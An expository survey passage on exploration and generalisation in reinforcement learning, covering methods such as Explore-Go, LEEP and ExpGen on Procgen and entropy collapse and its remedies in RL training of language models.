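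An agent that explores will also see the red background in the other three arms, where the best action is not down. Across all the reachable states, every colour appears with every arm, so only position still predicts the best action. Weltevrede and colleagues compare this to data augmentation. By moving to other arms, the agent creates extra examples of "top arm, go down" with different backgrounds, as a researcher might by recolouring the images.

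In 100 runs, ordinary PPO learned all four training tasks but did not reliably reach the centre when the background was a new colour. Another version, which took up to eight random steps at the start of each training episode before following PPO's policy, learned more slowly but did significantly better with the new colour.

The argument holds only if the agent can reach the varied states. If every red level started at the top and the agent couldn't reach the other arms, no amount of exploration would break the link between red and down.

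### Extra states with wrong values

In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede and colleagues found that training on extra states can also do some harm. They trained DQN agents in Four Rooms and added a small share of random transitions to the replay buffer. Performance hardly changed on the training levels and improved slightly on new ones, but the Q-values became less accurate on average over the reachable states.

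The errors come from the way Q-learning builds its targets. Suppose exploration takes the agent into a far corner of a room, where the policy would go left next but the agent has never tried that move. The target for the move into the corner then includes an estimated value for going left that isn't based on any data from that move. Even if the agent goes left once, the value of that move depends on the next state, where the same problem can arise. The network may fit these wrong targets by learning new accidental patterns, such as one colour combined with one position.

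Their method, Explore-Go, tries to add states without adding such errors. Each training episode has three steps:

1. The algorithm draws a random number of exploration steps, up to a fixed maximum.
2. The agent explores for that many steps and ignores the reward.
3. The agent treats wherever it ends up as a new starting point and tries to solve the level from there. It trains only on this last part.

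Since the agent follows its own policy from the new starting point, it gathers data about the actions its value estimates depend on. The method also works with PPO, because it changes where the agent starts but not how it acts afterwards. Witty and colleagues similarly began Amidar games with 50 random actions.

In their main Four Rooms experiments, Weltevrede and colleagues ran each method 20 times, using 200 training levels and 200 unreachable test levels. They compared Explore-Go with two agents that explored throughout training. One used copies with different exploration bonuses, as in EDE, and the other had a larger bonus. The agent with varied bonuses explored more of the available states and actions than Explore-Go did, but its Q-values were less accurate and it did worse on new levels. The larger bonus made the DQN agent explore more widely and its replay buffer more diverse, but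 it didn't make the agent's values more accurate, and this agent also did worse than Explore-Go on new levels.

This fits the idea that both coverage and accurate values matter, but Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't fully isolate the trade-off. Explore-Go changes both the agent's starting points and the accuracy of its values, and either change could explain the improvement.

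With PPO, Explore-Go again improved performance on new levels, although the agents did worse on the training levels. In a first-person maze from the game ViZDoom, agents performed about the same in training and significantly better on new goals and starting positions. Explore-Go also brought gains for SAC on two simulated control tasks, so SAC's entropy reward had evidently not given it all the variety it could use. Explore-Go made these gains with less training data than the ordinary agents had, because its exploration steps count towards the total number of steps.

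In the earlier *Explore-Go* paper, Weltevrede and colleagues saw no clear difference between Explore-Go and PPO in 11 of the 16 Procgen games. Explore-Go seemed better in three and slightly worse in two, with only five runs per game. In all three games where it seemed to help, other objects move by themselves, so the agent can reach a varied state without doing much. The researchers suspect that their exploration agent was poor at finding new states in the other games.

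### When a random policy is best

Exploration can help an agent generalise by improving its training data, but random actions can also help directly during testing, because the agent has incomplete information about what a new level requires. Some deterministic policy is optimal when an agent can observe the full state. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021) argue in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that this rule fails in practice when the agent has trained on only a few levels.

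Suppose several environments M are all consistent with the training data D. They agree on the training levels but differ on the new ones. A policy's expected return in the test is its average over these environments, weighted by how probable each one is:

J(π) = E[ J_M(π) ], with M drawn from P(M | D)

The agent may see everything on the screen but still not know which Markov decision process (MDP) it is in. Ghosh and colleagues call this problem an epistemic partially observable MDP, or epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge.

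An experiment with photographs of clothing shows how an agent can get stuck repeating a mistake in unseen states. The agent has to name the type of garment. It loses 1 point for each wrong guess and keeps trying with the same picture until it is right or has made 20 guesses. A DQN agent trained on 10,000 pictures learned to give one answer for each picture. When its answer to a new picture was wrong, it repeated that answer until the episode ended. Two variants did better on new pictures, although all three agents performed equally well in training. One variant guessed at random after its first mistake, and the other worked down its list of most likely answers.

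The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose a picture is a shirt with probability 0.9 and a coat with probability 0.1.

| Strategy | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|
| Always "shirt" | 2.0 |
| "Shirt" with probability 0.75, "coat" with 0.25, on every guess | 0.6 |
| "Shirt" first, then "coat" | 0.1 |

The best strategy without memory, shown in the middle row, follows the same square-root rule as the earlier example of the cookie in one of two jars.

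Under uncertainty, the best policy can also be cautious instead of random. Suppose two environments are equally likely. One action earns 1 in the first environment and −2 in the second, another earns −2 in the first and 1 in the second, and a third always earns 0. Each of the first two actions is optimal in one environment but averages −0.5 across both. The third is optimal in neither environment, but it is the best choice for an agent that doesn't know which one it is in.

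### Randomness in the right places

Maximum-entropy training encourages stochastic policies, which can be best in a new level. Ghosh and colleagues show that it can work well in some problems, including a version of the guessing game, but that it can also fail badly.

Their counterexample is a tree in which the agent goes left or right at each level. The goal is either at the far left or at the far right of the bottom row, with equal probability, and after a miss the agent starts again from the top. The best policy without memory chooses a side at random at the top, then keeps going the same way. The table gives the chance of success on each attempt in a tree with ten decisions.

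| Policy | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|
| Always left | 100% or 0%, depending on where the goal is |
| Random at the top, then consistent | 50% |
| Random at the top, then consistent 90% of the time at each step | 19% |
| Random throughout | 0.1% |

The first policy never succeeds if the goal is on the right. The third is random in the one place where randomness helps, but fails in most attempts because it is also slightly random everywhere else. In a deep enough tree, any policy with some minimum entropy in every state does hardly better than choosing at random throughout.

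SAC's policy entropy need not have such a minimum, but it depends on differences between Q-values, which can be arbitrary in an unfamiliar state. The agent needs some measure of its uncertainty to act randomly in the states where randomness is useful.

Ghosh and colleagues' method, LEEP, trains four PPO policies on overlapping samples of the training levels. It combines them by taking the highest probability any of the four assigns to each action, then rescaling these probabilities to sum to 1. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.9, the combined policy chooses each half the time. If all four give 0.9 and 0.1, so does the combined policy. Training also penalises each policy for departing from the combined one.

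On new Procgen levels, LEEP did better than PPO with an entropy bonus in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball, and about as well in BigFish. With only 50 training mazes, PPO's performance on new mazes fell during training until it was worse than a random policy's. LEEP avoided this decline, which the entropy bonus alone did not prevent in PPO.

### Exploring during the test

LEEP's combined policy becomes more random when its members disagree, but random moves are a slow way to search a maze. *Explore to Generalize in Zero-Shot RL* (Zisselman, Lavie and colleagues, 2023) replaces these random moves with a policy trained to explore. This policy maximises state entropy within an episode and has a memory, so it can avoid places it has already been.

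In the experiments, this exploration policy generalised unusually well to new levels. The table gives the generalisation gap after training on 200 levels, with each policy scored on its own objective.

| Game | Trained to explore | Trained for reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1.7% | 38.8% |
| Jumper | 8.5% | 27.5% |
| Miner | 4.3% | 13.1% |

A possible reason is that an exploration policy has no particular goal position to memorise. In a related experiment, Zisselman and colleagues hid the walls and goal of each maze and trained an agent with memory on 128 mazes. It succeeded in 85% of the training mazes but did no better than a random policy in new ones. They had expected such an agent to move around until it recognised which training maze it was in.

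ExpGen trains ten policies for reward and one for exploration. At each step of the test, if enough of the ten policies choose the same action, the agent takes it. Otherwise, the agent follows the exploration policy for a random number of steps to try to reach a state where enough of them agree. Randomising the number of steps keeps the agent from moving back and forth between two states forever.

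The table gives average scores on new levels of some Procgen games after training on 200 levels. IDAAC is a variant of PPO that learns the policy separately from the values and trains the network to ignore irrelevant features. ExpGen can use either PPO or IDAAC to train its ten policies.

| Game | PPO | LEEP | IDAAC | ExpGen with PPO | ExpGen with IDAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 5.6 | 6.6 | 5.6 | 8.3 | 7.8 |
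| Heist | 2.4 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| Jumper | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 6.8 |
| BigFish | 2.9 | 4.9 | 18.5 | 6.0 | 18.5 |
| Plunder | 7.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 5.5 | 23.6 |
| Leaper | 4.9 | 4.4 | 7.7 | 4.0 | 7.6 |
| Dodgeball | 2.2 | 1.9 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 2.8 |

ExpGen with PPO solved 83% of new mazes and 74% of new Heist levels, where the agent collects keys to open locks. In Plunder and Leaper it scored below plain PPO. IDAAC was far better in BigFish and Plunder, where learning to ignore differences in appearance seems to matter more than searching, and combining ExpGen with IDAAC preserved those scores. No method did well in Dodgeball. LEEP's low scores in several games may partly reflect its training budget, which it divides among four policies.

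Zisselman and colleagues also trained a single policy on a weighted sum of the ordinary reward and the exploration reward. With the best weights, it did better than PPO on new mazes but never matched ExpGen. ExpGen therefore seems to have benefited from choosing when to explore, as well as from learning how to explore.

ExpGen relies on disagreement between policies because any single policy may be confidently wrong. In CoinRun, a single policy's entropy was a weak sign that a level was new. But ten policies trained on the same levels can make the same mistake. If the coin was always at the right-hand end in training, all ten would probably agree on running past a coin that had moved, so the agent would never switch to exploring.

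The method also assumes that exploring is safe. In Procgen, a fatal mistake only ends the current episode, but Zisselman and colleagues warn that a wrong action can be disastrous in some settings and that an agent should then limit its exploration during use. They suggest adding a group of networks that estimate how good each action is compared with the policy's average, so that the agent can avoid actions the networks agree are bad. They have not tested this idea, and the networks would also have to judge actions in unfamiliar states.

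## Randomness in reinforcement learning for language models

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. In reinforcement learning, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to every token in its vocabulary, which often contains more than 100,000 tokens.

A prompt is like a level in a game. The model gives every continuation of a training prompt some probability, so all of them are reachable. But the model can't choose a different prompt, so any text that follows a new prompt is unreachable during training. This is true even if the new prompt is a problem much like the training problems, so it matters how far the test problems differ from them.

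Much of the research uses tasks with answers that a program can check, such as maths problems or code with tests. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A common algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO with no critic. For each prompt it samples a group of responses, and every token in a response gets the same advantage:

A = (reward − group's mean reward) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

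In GRPO, if two of eight responses are right and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the advantage is about 1.73 for tokens in the right responses and −0.58 for tokens in the others. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, so the responses need to differ from one another.

### Sampling temperature and the entropy bonus

The network computes a score z for each token, called a logit. Sampling temperature T rescales these scores before they become probabilities:

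π_T(a|s) ∝ exp(z_a / T)

At a temperature of T = 1, the model samples from its own probabilities. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, raising T to 1.5 changes them to 0.81 and 0.19. As T approaches 0, the probability of picking the most likely token approaches 1.

Raising the sampling temperature during training resembles adding action noise, because it changes which responses the model learns from but adds no term to the objective. Researchers can lower the temperature afterwards. An entropy bonus, as in PPO, trains the model itself to be more random, so its responses vary more at any temperature after training.

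Temperature also can't change the order in which the model ranks tokens. A token ranked fiftieth is still fiftieth at T = 1.5, even if a solution depends on it. Venkatkrishna, Daheim and Gurevych (2026) point out in *Parameter Exploration for RLVR via Variational Learning* that this limits which responses the model can discover.

Temperature is an imperfect analogue of action noise. Unlike DDPG's policy, a language model is stochastic from the start. DDPG's noise is equally large in every state, while temperature has less effect where the model strongly prefers one token to a few alternatives. For example, probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001 become 0.99 and 0.01 at T = 1.5.

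Each token stays in the text and influences everything after it, so sampling noise does not cancel out over time as white noise on a robot's joints tends to. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) finds that the average entropy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct falls as a response gets longer, and argues that exploration is most useful near the beginning.

Pretraining has the biggest effect on what a language model explores. A model that picked tokens uniformly at random would almost never write a sentence, let alone a proof. Pretraining makes sensible text likely enough for reinforcement learning to work, but it also leaves some correct solutions so unlikely that the model rarely samples them.

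### Entropy collapse

During RLVR, a model's policy entropy often falls quickly towards zero, which researchers call entropy collapse. The model then gives nearly the same response to a prompt every time, so fewer groups of sampled responses contain the mix of right and wrong answers it learns from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps as it stopped exploring.

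Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, measured the collapse in 11 models with between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They trained the models on maths and code without an entropy bonus or a penalty for moving away from the original model. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the improvement in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps. They found that a simple curve fitted the relation between entropy H and test performance R:

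R = −a exp(H) + b

The constants a and b depend on the model and the training data. Since exp(0) = 1, performance reaches its maximum of b − a when entropy is zero. For example, with a = 0.2 and b = 0.7, a model scores 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1, and 50% at zero.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of models from the Qwen2.5 family and used it to predict the next 200. Its predictions of final performance were off by about 0.5 percentage points in maths and 1.9 in code. Three training algorithms gave the same curve for one of the models.

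The fit doesn't prove that falling entropy causes performance to level off, because both change during training. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relation may not be universal, since studies with other models or off-policy data found different patterns.

More recent results show that models can perform well with low entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several training methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its models still solved 61% and 71% of the problems in MATH500, a standard maths test. Methods that preserved more entropy did not consistently score higher.

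### Why entropy falls

Cui and colleagues explain the collapse by looking at which tokens training reinforces. For one type of policy-gradient update, the change in entropy in a state is approximately

ΔH ≈ −η Cov( log π(a|s), A(s, a) )

where η is the learning rate. The covariance is positive if the tokens with high advantages are mostly ones the model already considered likely. Reinforcing those tokens concentrates the probabilities further, so entropy falls.

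A distribution over two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.325 nats. Raising the likelier token's logit by 0.2 reduces the entropy to 0.287, while raising the other's by 0.2 increases it to 0.366. A pretrained model's likely choices are often right, especially on easy problems, so updates that raise the likelier token's logit dominate. In the experiments, the covariance stayed positive throughout training and was smaller for harder problems.

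The formula assumes that each token in each state has its own adjustable logit, which is true of a table but not of a neural network. Cui and colleagues still found that changes in entropy closely followed the covariance when they trained a 7-billion-parameter model. A tiny share of tokens had a very large effect on entropy. At the first training step, covariance averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.654 over the top 0.02%.

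*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also identifies tokens with positive advantages as the main cause of entropy collapse. It finds that the clipping threshold, the use of off-policy data and the diversity of the training problems all affect how entropy changes.

### Entropy bonuses and asymmetric clipping

Cui and colleagues tried adding an entropy bonus but found it hard to tune. Coefficients of 0.0001 and 0.001 had little effect, while 0.01 made entropy grow out of control. A coefficient of 0.005 kept entropy stable but didn't improve on the other methods.

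The size of the vocabulary may be part of the problem. Suppose the best token has a probability of 0.99. If one sensible alternative has the other 0.01, the entropy is about 0.056 nats. If 100,000 irrelevant tokens share it equally, the entropy is about 0.171 nats, three times as much. The entropy bonus is therefore larger when the remaining probability is spread over irrelevant tokens than when it goes to a sensible alternative. In a response of 1,000 tokens, a 1% chance of an irrelevant token at each step would produce about ten of them.

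High temperatures carry a similar risk. In the second case, raising T to 1.5 would reduce the best token's probability from 0.99 to about 0.32. In practice, the other tokens' probabilities are less evenly spread, so the drop is usually smaller. *STARE* (2026) notes that a higher temperature only delays entropy collapse.

Another remedy changes PPO's clipping, which GRPO also uses. With the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio, a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to about 0.012 before clipping stops the increase. Clipping never restricts increases for a token at 0.9, because its limit would be 1.08 and a probability cannot exceed 1. *DAPO* (2025) therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28 and leaves the lower one at 0.8. If a rare token reached the limit in ten successive rounds, its probability would rise from 0.01 to about 0.12, compared with 0.06 under the usual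 limit. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also links clipping at the upper limit to lower entropy.

*DAPO* reports a score of 50% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a maths competition, compared with 30% for ordinary GRPO. Only 2 of those 20 points came when the researchers added the higher limit. The largest gain, 8 points, came from replacing prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong. The higher limit has no effect if every update uses only responses from the current model, because the ratio is then always 1.

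Cui and colleagues propose two methods that limit updates on the few tokens with the highest covariance. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, while KL-Cov penalises changes to their probabilities. The table gives average scores on seven maths tests.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6% | 45.8% |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8% | 47.2% |
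| Clip-Cov | 40.4% | 50.3% |
| KL-Cov | 40.6% | 52.2% |

Results from 2026 are less encouraging. KL-Cov scored slightly below ordinary GRPO on both models that Venkatkrishna and colleagues tested. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, KL-Cov had the highest average score of any method at 7 billion parameters, but the Clip-Cov run's MATH500 score fell from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps as its responses grew until they hit the length limit. Nearly every response was then wrong, so the model received almost no signal to help it recover.

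### Entropy constraints in the output layer

*Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) introduces ERA, a method that controls entropy by transforming the network's outputs instead of adding a bonus to the objective. For robots, it adjusts the standard deviations of the actions to keep average entropy above a minimum.

The same approach would work badly for text because most tokens are nearly determined by what comes before them, and forcing randomness on every token could ruin a whole response. For language models, ERA therefore leaves sampling alone and changes only the update. It measures entropy over the 20% highest-entropy tokens in each response, which tend to be where the reasoning could go in different directions. If that entropy is too low and the response has a positive advantage, the update multiplies the logits by 2 and halves the advantage.

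Doubling the logits makes the probabilities more extreme, but training then does less to reinforce choices the model already favours. This is because an update raises a token's logit in proportion to (1 − p)A, where p is the token's probability and A is the advantage, so it has little effect when p is close to 1. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, doubling the logits changes these to 0.988 and 0.012. The update to the likelier token's logit then falls from 0.1A to 0.012A, while the update to the rarer token's logit rises from 0.9A to 0.988A.

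On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ERA averaged 50.2% across six maths tests, compared with 45.7% for GRPO and 46.6% for KL-Cov. Kang, Liao and colleagues prove that ERA keeps entropy above a minimum under certain assumptions, and entropy stayed stable in their experiments.

### Noise in the weights

Quantisation stores a model's weights with fewer bits, which saves memory but introduces rounding errors. *QeRL* (2025) found that these errors raise policy entropy during reinforcement learning, and compared them to parameter noise. Unlike ordinary parameter noise, the errors stay the same throughout training, so *QeRL* adds fresh random noise that shrinks over time.

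The table gives scores on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Except in the last row, the researchers kept the main weights fixed and trained a small set of additional ones.

| Main weights | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 76.1% | 88.1% |
| 4-bit, NF4 format | 76.1% | 85.0% |
| 4-bit, MXFP4 format | 73.4% | 86.4% |
| 4-bit, NVFP4 format | 83.3% | 88.5% |
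| NVFP4 with added noise | 83.7% | 90.8% |
| 16-bit, all weights trained | 84.4% | 91.2% |

Of the three 4-bit formats, only NVFP4 beat the 16-bit weights, which suggests that rounding errors are not helpful in themselves. Quantisation also makes the model less accurate before training, which may cancel out any benefit from exploration. On harder problems, the added noise raised the average score of a 14-billion-parameter model from 40.5% to 42.0% but lowered that of a 7-billion-parameter model from 37.0% to 36.4%.

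*Learning to Explore with Parameter-Space Noise* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary parameter noise. A perturbed copy of the model generates each whole response, and GRPO trains the original model on these responses.

With simple fixed noise, a 4-billion-parameter model's chance of solving a problem in one attempt fell from 33.8% to 31.9%, while its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts rose from 72.0% to 72.5%. Noise that adapted to the model's confidence and the similarity of its responses worked better on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model's chance of solving a problem within two attempts rose from 42.7% to 44.1%, and within 256 attempts from 74.7% to 79.5%.

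Bai and colleagues also compared fixed weight noise with the best of several training temperatures. On AIME 2024, weight noise led by 8.9 points at 256 attempts, but the test has only 30 problems, so the lead amounts to fewer than three problems. On three other tests, the lead was between 0.1 and 2.2 points. Training temperatures above 1.5 made results worse.

Venkatkrishna and colleagues compared noise and entropy regularisation most directly. Their best method, C3PO, learns how much noise to add to each weight. For each prompt, four perturbed copies of the model write four responses each, and GRPO compares all 16. The table gives average single-attempt success rates on six maths tests.

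| Training method | Olmo-3 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.0% | 45.4% |
| With an entropy term | 42.4% | 43.0% |
| With a higher temperature when entropy collapses | 41.5% | 45.8% |
| With KL-Cov | 42.3% | 45.1% |
| C3PO (noise in the weights) | 44.0% | 46.9% |

On both models, GRPO with an entropy term scored lower than ordinary GRPO, and C3PO, which adds noise to the weights, scored higher. The standard errors are between 0.3 and 0.5 points, so C3PO's lead over GRPO is clearer on the Qwen model. These errors measure variation between responses, not between training runs. C3PO also uses a different optimiser and an extra correction for the mismatch between the perturbed copies and the model being trained, so the noise may not explain the whole gain.

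### Tests on unfamiliar kinds of problem

All the scores so far come from maths tests. The models had not seen these problems before, but they had trained on other maths problems.

Entropy collapse carries over to new prompts. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) reports that entropy on the training problems predicts entropy on unseen test sets well. A model that has become nearly deterministic in training will therefore tend to be nearly deterministic on new problems, whether or not its answers are right. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* found that models with more severe collapse were also worse calibrated, so their confidence predicted their accuracy less well.

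Kang, Liao and colleagues tested whether preserving entropy helps a model with kinds of problem it wasn't trained on. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths, then tested it on ARC-C (school science questions), GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) and MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects). ERA outperformed GRPO by an average of 16.9%. This is probably a relative gain, like the other percentages they highlight, which would make the gain in percentage points smaller.

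The result suggests that controlling entropy can help outside the training domain. ERA may have taught the model more general skills, or GRPO may have done more damage to the model's existing knowledge. The test did not include a model trained with a higher temperature or with noise in its weights.

None of these studies compares noise with entropy regularisation on an unfamiliar kind of problem. C3PO's advantage over the entropy term was measured on maths tests after training on maths, and ERA's advantage on other subjects was measured against GRPO alone.
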